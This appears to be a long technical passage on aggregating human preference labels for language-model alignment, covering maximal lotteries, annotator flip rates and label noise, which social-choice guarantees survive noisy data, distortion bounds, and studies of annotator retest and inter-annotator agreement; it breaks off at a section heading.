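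which is exactly the payoff in the theorem. For example, if 30 people prefer a, 10 prefer b and 60 flip a coin, the expected count is 60 to 40. The margin of 0.2 is the same as the lead of 20 votes in 100 that a has among people with a preference.

Munos and colleagues' example with three types of people depends heavily on such random choices. Between 65 and 70 percent of the population choose at random in each contest, but each response still gets a weight equal to the share of one of the types.

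The data must keep the coin flips or replace them with half votes. Suppose Munos and colleagues' annotators could mark a tie, and the developer discarded the ties. Only one type of annotator has a preference in each contest, so every remaining margin would be 1 and the lottery would give each response one third. The developer should instead count each tie as half a vote for each side, which gives the same lottery as the coin flips with fewer labels. In the example of 30, 10 and 60 people, settling which option leads takes about 96 labels if indifferent people flip coins, but about 38 if they mark ties.

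The corollary doesn't cover people who have a preference but report it badly. A careless annotator with a flip rate close to 0.5 produces the same labels as an indifferent one, but a headcount should include the careless annotator's preference.

### Errors that favour one option

Errors can also be more common in one direction than the other. If people who prefer a flip at rate e₁ and people who prefer b flip at rate e₂, then

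observed margin = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × headcount margin + (e₂ − e₁).

The first term is the usual shrinkage toward a tie. The second is a shift that remains even when equal numbers of annotators prefer each option, so biased errors can create a majority where none exists.

Suppose b is longer than a, and some annotators mistake length for quality. On a careful reading, 60 percent of annotators would prefer a, but 30 percent of them mark b by mistake. Of the annotators who would prefer b, 10 percent mark a by mistake. The observed share for a is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, so b appears to win. With these error rates, a gets a majority of the marks only if more than two thirds of annotators would prefer it on a careful reading.

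If annotators sometimes pick whichever response comes first, showing the two in random order makes those picks equally likely to favor either response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend this because their corollary requires indifferent people to choose each response with equal probability. Randomizing the order can't remove a bias toward longer responses, because a response's length doesn't depend on its position. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) therefore tests its training method on two kinds of corrupted data, one with random flips and one with length-dependent flips that create a bias toward shorter responses.

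### Experiments with flipped labels

In 2024, Swamy and colleagues tested the effects of noise by deliberately reversing some of the preference labels in simulated control tasks, where the correct preference was always for the attempt with the higher reward. They compared their self-play algorithm, which used the flipped preferences directly, with a method that first learned a reward model. Self-play did about as well in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues explain that a learned model averages over many labels and cancels some of the noise. This is probably right, because uniform flips don't change which behaviour is best.

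In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observed the shrinkage in reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on four public preference datasets. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as the noise increased, but usually stayed on the same side of it. On one dataset the predictions became better calibrated, probably because the models had been overconfident.

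In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, swapping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. Swapping 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses fell much faster. It halved when 16 percent of the labels were swapped for the small model and 33 percent for the large one. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss this decline.

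Wu also swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs where the two responses had the closest scores. This nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest differences left most of it intact. This supports the concern that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. But Wu swapped every label in each group (a flip rate of 1), whereas inconsistent annotators would at worst make those labels random.

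Random errors in the labels can also lead to biased errors in the model. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between the scores and response length rose, from 0.16 to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. When half the labels are wrong, they contain no information about preferences, so the formula predicts a tie on every pair. The trained model instead tended to give longer responses higher scores.

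*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model scored 0.804 with 25 percent random labels, 0.757 with 50 percent and 0.532 with 100 percent. With only two possible labels, half of the random ones are correct, so 50 percent random labels correspond to a flip rate of about 0.25. That rate halves every margin, but the model still got about three quarters of the comparisons right.

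Wang and colleagues tested whether correcting for flips improves the language model itself. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on dialogues and had GPT-5 compare its answers with its answers from before preference training. As the share of labels they flipped rose from zero to 40 percent, the model's win rate fell from 85 to 70 percent with ordinary DPO and from 91 to 86 percent with the corrected loss. This is good evidence that the correction helps when most pairs have a better response that nearly everyone would recognize. The experiment doesn't test whether the correction recovers a 60/40 split, because the win rate depends on whether the model gives the better response, not on how well it estimates the share of people who prefer it.

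None of these label-flipping experiments on language data measured a maximal lottery over a cycle. They mostly tested whether the model still picked the right side of each pair, which is the part of the table that uniform flips are least likely to damage.

### What a near-tie costs

Suppose a and b are the only two options, and a table gives a share of 0.52 for a over b. The maximal lottery always picks a. If the number comes from 100 labels and the underlying share is 0.52, there was about a one in three chance that b would have come out ahead.

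If the public really is split 52 to 48, picking b by mistake makes only a small difference, disappointing 52 people in 100 instead of 48. The larger problem is that nearly half the population gets nothing whichever option wins, and collecting more labels can't change that.

A person who values a and b almost equally loses very little by getting b instead of a. In a Bradley-Terry model, if the person picks a 52 percent of the time, a's score is only 0.08 higher than b's. The loss is small only if the person chooses inconsistently because the options are close. Someone who strongly prefers a but reads carelessly could also pick it 52 percent of the time, and would lose much more by getting b.

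A preference model may also output 0.52 because its training data contained nothing similar. The true share could then be 0.9 or 0.1, and the model's slight lean toward option a is little better than a guess. If it's wrong, the lottery picks the option that 90 people in 100 like less, when it could have disappointed only 10. Near-ties of this kind do the most harm, but they also take the fewest labels to fix, since about six from consistent annotators are typically enough to show which option the majority prefers in a 90/10 split.

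Picking the wrong response does more harm when a near-tie is spurious. If 70 people in 100 prefer a and everyone has a flip rate of 0.45, the observed share is again 0.52, but picking b disappoints 40 more people than picking a would, compared with 4 more in the public that is truly split 52 to 48. Finding out which response most people prefer takes about 2,400 labels in both cases. When the near-tie is spurious, the developer can cut this to 96 by reducing the flip rate from 0.45 to 0.25, for example with shorter responses or more time per comparison.

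## Which guarantees survive under each reading

Some of what voting theorists have proved about maximal lotteries is true of any margin matrix, wherever its numbers came from. The other results are about voters and hold only if the matrix records people's preferences in the right way. A developer who computes a lottery from a preference model's output can rely on the results about the matrix but can't assume that the results about voters hold.

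### Facts about any matrix

Khalaf and colleagues list several properties that hold for any square table of numbers between −1 and 1 with M(b,a) = −M(a,b). A maximal lottery always exists, doesn't lose on average to any rival and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If someone adds a copy of an option with identical margins, the copies share that option's probability and nothing else changes.

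These guarantees hold under every reading, but they mean something different under each. Suppose a lottery has an expected margin of zero against some rival. If the entries are shares of people, a random person is as likely to prefer the lottery's draw as the rival's. If they are one person's choice probabilities, that person would pick the lottery's draw half the time. If they are a model's estimates, the model predicts a tie, but people's actual preferences may differ. If they come from noisy choosers, who have stable preferences but sometimes report the opposite, the lottery wins half of the labels, but far fewer than half of the people could actually prefer its draw.

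The guarantee about copies requires identical margins, which are rare in a table of raw counts. If two identical responses each get 100 labels against a third, their shares will usually differ by several percentage points. A preference model avoids this problem because it gives identical texts identical estimates. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, in their robust lotteries, adding a variant that does no better than the original against any option leaves the probabilities of all unrelated options unchanged. The same argument proves this stronger result for ordinary maximal lotteries. It holds even if a hundred such variants are added, but a paraphrase that does better than the original against some options and worse against others can change those probabilities.

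### Claims about people

The majority-rule guarantee requires the Condorcet winner in the table to be the option that most people prefer to each of the others. On the share reading, this is true by definition. For noisy choosers, it is true if, on every pair, the flip rate is below 0.5 and the same for supporters of both options. Otherwise the table can show the wrong winner, as in the 60/40 vote that careless annotators reversed. For a single person, the majority is a majority of occasions, so the winner is the option that person usually picks over each of the others.

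Agreement between electorates (population consistency) holds because merging two groups averages their margins, and it survives a good deal of noise. Suppose the flip rate is 0.1 in one country and 0.3 in another. The margins shrink to 80 percent and 40 percent of their true size, which changes neither country's lottery. Apart from its scale, the merged table is still a weighted average of the two true tables, with less weight on the noisier country. A lottery that is maximal for both countries is therefore maximal for the merged table too.

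The average has to use the same weights for every pair, but a preference model's training data may weight the countries differently from pair to pair. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a in both countries, by margins of 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Each country's lottery gives every option one third. If the first country supplies 90 percent of the labels on a and b but 10 percent of the labels on the other pairs, the pooled margins are 0.28 for a over b and 0.12 for the other two pairs. The lottery for the pooled margins gives c 54 percent, more than either country's own lottery does.

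Participation means that nobody gets a worse result by voting. Let q be the maximal lottery without some annotator and p the maximal lottery with that annotator included. Let V(p,q) be the margin of p over q among everyone else, in votes, and φ(p,q) the annotator's own margin. V(p,q) + φ(p,q) is at least zero because p is maximal with the annotator included, and V(p,q) is at most zero because q is maximal without the annotator. So φ(p,q) is at least zero, which means the annotator is at least as likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q as the reverse.

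This proof assumes that the annotator votes on every pair, but most annotators label only a few. Suppose each pair has 20 labels, with a ahead of b by 13 to 7, b ahead of c by 13 to 7, and c ahead of a by 12 to 8. The lottery gives a, b and c weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If another annotator, who ranks them a, b, c, labels only the first pair and honestly marks a, the weights become 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40, so c, the annotator's least favourite option, gains at the expense of both others. Labelling all three pairs would have produced 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41, which is no worse than the original lottery by the measure in the proof.

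The participation guarantee survives an annotator's random errors if they have the same flip rate e < 1/2 on every pair and the table records their long-run choice frequencies. Their contribution is then (1 − 2e)·φ, which has the same sign as φ, their contribution without errors. There is no such result for a preference model, because one more person's labels can change the estimates for pairs that person never saw.

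### Options that everyone likes less

A voting rule should never choose an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. Maximal lotteries have this property, often called unanimity or Pareto efficiency, whenever the preferred option also does at least as well against everything else. Suppose a beats b and does at least as well as b against every other option. If a lottery gives b some probability, moving that probability to a creates a new lottery. Whatever option the original lottery draws, a does at least as well against it as b does, and a does better if that option is a or b. Since the original ties with itself, the new lottery beats it, so the original wasn't maximal. Every maximal lottery therefore gives b zero probability.

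People with fixed rankings always meet this condition. If everyone ranks a above b, anyone who prefers b to c also prefers a to c, so a's share against c is at least as large as b's.

People whose choices follow a Bradley-Terry model meet it too. If person i gives a a higher score than b, then for every option c,

1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ(a) − sᵢ(c))) > 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ(b) − sᵢ(c))).

The inequality holds for each person, so it also holds for the average, which is the pooled probability that Dong and colleagues define. People can differ in their scores and in how noisy their choices are, as long as making an option more attractive raises a person's chance of picking it against every rival. The inequality also holds if each person's flip rate is the same for all pairs.

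Unanimity can fail when a person's error rate depends on the pair. Suppose 60 percent of people rank the options a, b, c and 40 percent rank them c, a, b, so everyone prefers a to b. When comparing a with c, people in the larger group mark c by mistake 30 percent of the time, and nobody makes any other mistakes. Then a beats b by 100 to 0, b beats c by 60 to 40, and c beats a by 58 to 42. The maximal lottery gives 15 percent to a, 12 percent to b and 74 percent to c. Option b gets a share even though nobody marked it over a, and a, the true Condorcet winner, gets only slightly more than b.

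Unequal labelling can produce the same table without any mistakes. This happens if the larger group supplies 60 percent of the labels on b and c but only 42 percent of those on a and c.

A model can also get a unanimous preference wrong even when it is fitted to every annotator's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward model can score a response below one that every annotator likes less. The same few parameters set every score, so fitting other comparisons well may mean getting the unanimous pair wrong. The theorem is about reward models, but pairwise preference models also share parameters between pairs.

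| Property | Shares of people | One person's choices | Model estimates | Noisy choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expected loss to any rival | In votes | In that person's choices | In predicted wins | In labels, but perhaps not in votes |
| Picks the Condorcet winner | The majority's choice | What the person usually picks | The model's predicted winner | The majority's choice if both sides have the same flip rate on each pair |
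| Ignores exact copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with unlimited labels |
| Groups that accept a lottery separately accept it together | Yes | Yes, for two sets of occasions | Only if each group's share of the labels is the same on every pair | If each group has a single flip rate |
| Taking part never hurts | If the person labels every pair | Yes, for one more complete set of answers | No guarantee | If the person labels every pair with one flip rate |
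| Never picks what everyone likes less | Yes | If the person has a ranking at every moment, or Bradley-Terry scores | No guarantee | If each person has one flip rate, or Bradley-Terry scores |

### When the right side of 0.5 is enough

A preference model's estimates are never exactly right, so it is useful to know how wrong they can be before a guarantee fails. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the payoff in the game behind NLHF. The first player receives Ψ(P(a over b)) instead of P(a over b), where Ψ is a function from probabilities to numbers. The paper examines which functions preserve which properties.

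For Condorcet consistency, the game must have only one solution whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and that solution must be the winner. This happens if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t from ½ to 1, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.

This is enough because a player who always names the Condorcet winner receives at least Ψ(½) against any opponent. Any other strategy sometimes names something else, so it averages less than Ψ(½) against an opponent who always names the winner. Ψ doesn't have to be increasing, so a true probability of 0.9 could give a smaller payoff than one of 0.6.

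Shi and colleagues treat a trained preference model as a distorted version of the true probabilities. If the model puts every pair on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, and gives exactly 0.5 to any response compared with itself, training still finds the Condorcet winner. The proof uses only comparisons involving the winner, so the model could be wrong about every pair of losing responses without affecting the result.

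When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural target is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside it. A method is Smith consistent if it never puts probability outside this set. For functions that are continuous at ½, Shi and colleagues prove that this requires Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) below ½, as before, and also

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½).

This second condition is antisymmetry around 0.5, which means that a preference model's P(a over b) and P(b over a) must add up to 1.

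A model without antisymmetry can lead training to a response outside the Smith set. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle, and a fourth response, d, loses narrowly to all three. For each pair in the cycle, the model gives the winner 0.7 when the winner is listed first, but gives the loser only 0.1 when the loser is listed first. It gives d 0.45 against each of the others. Against an opponent who picks a, b and c equally often, each of those three averages (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43, while d earns 0.45. The solution is to choose d every time, although d loses every comparison and the model puts every winner above 0.5 and every loser below it. Averaging the two orders restores antisymmetry, and the solution then gives d zero probability. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee antisymmetry.

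The log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), also satisfy both conditions. With the probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 from the worked example, using the log-odds as the payoff gives weights of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.38 instead of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Both lotteries stay inside the Smith set, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth choice of Ψ makes the equilibrium match a chosen target distribution in general, even if the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

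All of these results assume that no two responses tie. Shi and colleagues defend this by noting that an odd number of labelers can't tie and that a more precise comparison can settle any tie. This defense works when the probability is a share of annotators, but when each person's choices are noisy, the probability itself can be exactly 0.5 if one side makes more mistakes than the other, and more labels won't break that tie. Ties also break the rule that the lottery mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner. If the only two options tie, neither is a Condorcet winner, but always picking one of them is still a maximal lottery.

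The protection is weakest for near-ties, because a small error can move an estimate across 0.5. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An estimate of a true probability of 0.6 almost never falls below 0.5, but an estimate of 0.52 does so about 25 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a Condorcet winner that beats each of ten rivals with probability 0.52 would keep all ten wins only about 5 percent of the time. With probabilities of 0.6, it would keep them more than 99 percent of the time. Inconsistent annotators pull clear majorities toward 0.5, where the model is most likely to get the winner wrong.

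A maximal lottery can violate unanimity even when it is computed from a table with every majority in the right direction. Suppose three equal groups rank four options, from best to worst, as abcd, cdab and dabc. Everyone prefers a to b, and the true maximal lottery gives a, c and d one third each. If everyone has a flip rate of 0.45 when comparing a with b or with c, and makes no other errors, no majority changes direction, but a's margins over b and c fall to 0.10 and 0.03. The lottery then gives b, c and d one third each and a nothing. Smith consistency doesn't rule out this result because all four options are in the Smith set.

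### Noise as a measure of how much people care

So far, noise has only done damage. In the model of Gölz and colleagues it can also help, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and picks a over b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(a) − u(b))).

Everyone has the same β. It measures consistency, so a larger β means less noise. (Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature, but it works like the inverse of one.)

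Under this model, the margin is the average over users of tanh(βd/2), where d is the difference between a user's utilities for a and b. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is almost straight near zero. When β is small, users count roughly in proportion to their utility differences, so the margin is roughly proportional to the difference in average utility. When β is large, nearly every user adds about 1 or −1, and the margin approaches that of a headcount. Someone with a utility difference of 1 counts about 9 times as much as someone with a difference of 0.1 if β is 1, about 4 times as much if β is 4.6, and only 1.3 times as much if β is 20.

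Gölz and colleagues measure the result by its distortion. This is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the possible average. For maximal lotteries with unlimited labels, the distortion is exactly

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

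which they also write as (½ + o(1))·β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows.

The proof starts from a fact about the matrix, that the lottery has at least even odds against every rival, including the option with the highest average utility. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so a straight line can limit how often one option beats another. Write W for average utility, p for the lottery and x for the best option. Then

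P(p over x) − ½ ≤ β·(¼·W(p) − ℓ·W(x)),

where ℓ is the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and β. The left side is at least zero, so W(x)/W(p) can be at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above. The Bradley-Terry assumption is what turns a fact about the matrix into a guarantee about people's welfare.

Borda's rule, which picks the option with the highest average win rate, has a weaker guarantee than maximal lotteries. A reward model that can score each response independently ranks responses by their Borda scores, so reinforcement learning from human feedback follows Borda's rule if there is no penalty for leaving the reference model. Gölz and colleagues showed that Borda's distortion is at least (1 − o(1))·β and at most of order β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper bound to exactly twice the figure for maximal lotteries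 and proved the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent. Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 a plausible value for β, and a distortion of 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". The same bound holds for NLHF with a limit on how far the model can move from its reference model, if it is compared with other models within that limit. With such a limit, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially in β. In their example, most comparisons involve a third response that the limit rules out, so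 the reward model ranks the two available responses by how well they do against the third.

If people always pick the option they prefer, a vote for a looks the same whether the voter needs a or barely prefers it, so distortion can grow with the number of options, m. In the worst case, it is at least of order √m for any randomized rule and at least of order m² for any rule that chooses a single winner without randomness. This growth depends on allowing almost any pattern of utilities. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) cites a proof that if people and options are points in one space, and each person's disutility is their distance to the chosen option, maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3 for any number of options.

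No rule can beat the bound of Gölz and colleagues in general if each person labels one pair and there are many options. Suppose β is 4.6 and only one answer to a medical question warns about a rare drug interaction. For 10.5 percent of users, the answer with the warning has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0. For the rest, the answer with the warning has a utility of 0 and the others have a utility of 0.05. The minority picks the warning 99 percent of the time and the majority picks it 44 percent of the time, so every entry in the table is 0.5. The answer with the warning has an average utility of 0.105, against 0.045 for the others, but it can't be distinguished from them using the table.

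### Does noise really measure that?

The bound assumes that everyone has the same β. The data can't confirm this, because one person's choices depend only on β multiplied by the utility difference. Someone who picks option a 60 percent of the time might have a weak preference and choose carefully, or might have a strong preference but choose carelessly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating a person's consistency requires a calibration task with known rewards. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about noise that varies by prompt, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

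Noise that varies only by prompt does little harm here, since each prompt has its own lottery and its own β. Differences in noise between people are more serious. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a by 0.5 and have a β of 1, while 40 percent prefer b by 0.3 and have a β of 10. The first group picks a 62 percent of the time and the second picks b 95 percent of the time, so b wins 61 percent of the labels. The lottery therefore picks b, even though a has more supporters and a higher average utility (0.30 against 0.12, if each group gives its less preferred option a utility of 0). The loss in welfare can grow without limit if the differences in β can.

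*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise and interface design among the things that affect human judgments, and any of these could make β vary. To model such differences directly, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes giving each annotator their own consistency parameter, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets consistency depend on context to capture different levels of expertise.

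Noise might also be unrelated to strength of preference, as in the 2023 survey's alternative model, where people make errors at the same rate on every question. Under that model, the lottery is the same as if everyone had answered without error, and the welfare guarantee disappears. Agranov and Ortoleva's students fit neither model well, because their consistency seems to have depended more on how easy the gambles were to compare than on how much was at stake.

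Asking people directly how much they care doesn't provide a common scale either. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that some annotators bunch their scores together on a scale from 0 to 100, while others spread them out.

Alipour and Goyal raise another problem, which would remain even if everyone had the same β. People in the model choose based on the difference in utility between options, but distortion is a ratio. Utilities of 0.01 and 0.11 lead to the same choices as 0.51 and 0.61, although the better option has 11 times the utility of the other in the first pair and only 1.2 times in the second. A guarantee of 43 percent of the best possible average utility therefore depends on where zero is set.

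### Equal votes or average welfare

In the drug warning example, almost nine users in ten prefer an answer without the warning. Someone who believes in equal votes would say the 0.5 in the table makes this large majority look like a near-tie. But someone who cares about average welfare would say 0.5 is still too low, because the answer with the warning does more than twice as much good as any other.

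Equal votes don't require anyone to compare one person's utility with another's, and they don't give extra influence to people who happen to be careful, well rested or used to the task. Brandl and Brandt's version of Arrow's theorem also supports equal votes, since it requires individual preferences that ignore strength of feeling. The drawback is that a majority with a trivial preference can always outvote a minority with a serious need.

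Counting strength of preference avoids that, and it's what many people would want from a medical assistant. Maximizing average welfare is one way to do this, and protecting the worst off is another. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response is better for the worst off. With one label per person, a population indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one split between strong and opposite preferences.

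The two positions lead to different treatment of the same data. Suppose the developer asks every user about the warning many times and counts only each person's most frequent answer. Support for the warning falls from 50 percent to 10.5 percent, and the lottery no longer selects it. This correction works if the aim is a headcount, but it is a serious mistake if the aim is average welfare, because it discards the only evidence of how much each person cares. The developer could instead convert each person's choice frequencies into log-odds and average them. The minority's log-odds are 4.6 in favour of the warning and the majority's are 0.23 against it, so the average is about 0.28 in favour. The warning should therefore win if everyone has the same β.

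## How consistent annotators are when asked again

The examples so far used invented flip rates. To estimate a real one, researchers have to show the same people the same comparisons twice, which they have rarely done with language-model responses.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of whether people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them, includes a small test of annotator consistency. Participants supplied questions they had recently put to ChatGPT, and a language model answered each one twice, once with access to personal details about the participant and once without. The participant marked one response as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68.0 percent. When they had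 first called a response slightly better, they preferred it again 58.6 percent of the time.

### From retest agreement to a flip rate

These participants changed 32 percent of their answers, but that doesn't mean their flip rate was 0.32, because a mistake on either occasion is enough to change an answer. Suppose a participant has a stable preference and reports the opposite with probability e each time, independently. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so the retest agreement is

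r = (1 − e)² + e².

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2r − 1 = (1 − 2e)². The factor by which flips shrink a margin is therefore

1 − 2e = √(2r − 1).

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Flip rate | Margins shrink to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

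With a flip rate of 0.2, a 60/40 split looks like 56/44, and finding out which option leads takes nearly three times as many labels as it would with no flips. Even a unanimous population would look split 80/20. At the flip rate for slight preferences, 60/40 looks like 54/46, and finding the leader takes almost six times as many labels.

If the probability describes one person's random choices, the calculation is the same, but none of the answers is an error. Someone who picks one response 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent would make the same choice twice 68 percent of the time.

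The formula assumes that every comparison has the same flip rate. If the rates differ, it makes annotators look more reliable than they are. Suppose they make no mistakes on half of the comparisons and guess on the other half. Their average flip rate is 0.25, and the average margin halves. But their retest agreement is 75 percent, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 0.15 and a margin factor of 0.71 instead of 0.5.

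### How far to trust 75 comparisons

The 95 percent margin of error on the overall agreement is about 11 percentage points, so the flip rate could be between 0.12 and 0.31. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers come from only ten people. For slight preferences, the result is compatible with participants flipping a coin the second time. The gap between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance.

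Some of the 24 changed answers may have been ties rather than reversals, since the study counts a repeat as consistent only if the participant prefers the same response again. About 18 percent of all judgments in the study were ties. If the repeats had the same share of ties, around 13 of the 24 changed answers would be ties and 11 would be reversals. Leaving out the ties would then raise the agreement to 82 percent and halve the flip rate to 0.10.

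People can also have good reasons to change their answer. One participant asked when to work on a presentation that was due the next day. Three days later the presentation was over, so a detailed schedule for finishing it may have seemed less attractive.

Mistakes that people repeat have the opposite effect, because they make annotators look reliable. In this study, participants tended to prefer longer responses with more headings. If some of them mistook length for quality both times, their answers would count as consistent, and anyone who always picked the longer response would get a perfect consistency score.

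### Other repeated judgments

Most other studies that repeat questions have people classify or rate text, not choose between responses. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation, where researchers still measure this agreement. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), for example, measures the difference between an annotator's two scores for the same translation.

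Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks of 50 texts each. One task was deciding whether a message was offensive. The crowdworkers repeated their own earlier label 74.2 percent of the time, while two different crowdworkers agreed 66.7 percent of the time. These figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary text, because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

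The conversion to a flip rate works for the two tasks with only two possible labels. Agreement of 74.4 percent on offensive messages gives a flip rate of 0.15, and agreement of 80.5 percent on whether an expression refers to something gives 0.11. Abercrombie and colleagues chose a gap of two weeks because earlier studies had found that annotators become less consistent as the gap grows. This suggests that people who see a question again soon partly repeat their answer from memory, so a retest after three days could understate the flip rate.

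*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label passages from research papers, with 80 repeats hidden among them. The first annotator gave 61 of the repeats the same label as before, and the second did so for 67. The second annotator also called passages annoying more often in a batch labelled on a later day. Such a shift affects many labels at once, which violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent. The shift may matter less when people compare two responses, because an annotator in a stricter mood will usually be stricter with both.

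Similarity ratings seem to be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how alike two responses were on a five-point scale, and later repeated 24 of the ratings with the responses in the opposite order. People gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. But we can't calculate a flip rate for preferences from these ratings, since someone can be sure that two responses are alike without being sure which is better.

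Researchers can also check consistency without a second session. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for cycles among three options that an annotator has already compared in pairs. Suppose the annotator's true ranking is a, b, c and the flip rate is e on every pair. The answers form a cycle if only the comparison of a with c flips, or if only the other two do, so the probability is

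e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

The chance of a cycle in a triple is half the chance of a changed answer on a retest. A flip rate of 0.2 would therefore change 32 percent of answers on a retest and produce cycles in 16 percent of triples. Guessing every time would produce cycles in 25 percent. Counting cycles is easy, but anyone whose preferences really are cyclic would be classed as careless. The count also misses many errors if people confuse neighbouring options but rarely confuse the best with the worst.

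### Agreement between people

Far more studies report how often different people agree. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each pair and could not declare a tie. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts.

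The same figure could have come from experts who all had the same stable preference on every pair and a flip rate of 0.173. Two of them would agree with probability 0.827² + 0.173² = 0.714. Experts who never made a mistake would also agree this often if 82.7 percent of them preferred one report in each pair and 17.3 percent preferred the other. Lv and colleagues would have to ask the same experts again to tell these explanations apart. The percentage of unanimous votes doesn't help, because with three votes on two options it follows from the pairwise agreement.

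They treat 71.4 percent as a practical upper limit on how accurately any model trained on these labels can predict them. The real limit is probably higher. If the experts share a preference but have a flip rate of 0.173, a model that always predicted this preference would match the majority of three votes 92 percent of the time. The limit would be as low as 71.4 percent only if the experts agreed perfectly on about 43 percent of the pairs and their votes on the rest were as unpredictable as coin flips.

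*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly compares its model's accuracy of 72.8 percent on strong preferences with the retest agreement of 73.9 percent. But with a flip rate of 0.15, a perfect model would match 85 percent of the labels, so both models may have more room to improve than these comparisons suggest.

Agreement figures also depend on whether annotators can choose a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer in 44 percent of cases and preferred opposite ideas in 10 percent. In the remaining 46 percent, one chose a tie and the other didn't. Agreement is 44 percent if those cases count as disagreement and 90 percent if they don't.

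Some papers instead report a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people choosing the better of two research proposals had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were only two answers, both equally common, this would correspond to about 62 percent agreement.

Participants in the memory study agreed with themselves slightly less often than Lv and colleagues' experts agreed with each other. This doesn't show that all disagreement is noise, because the tasks were very different. The experts had passed a test on practice pairs, and their guidelines encouraged them to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. The participants in the memory study gave their personal reactions to answers to their own questions.

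### What published noise rates count

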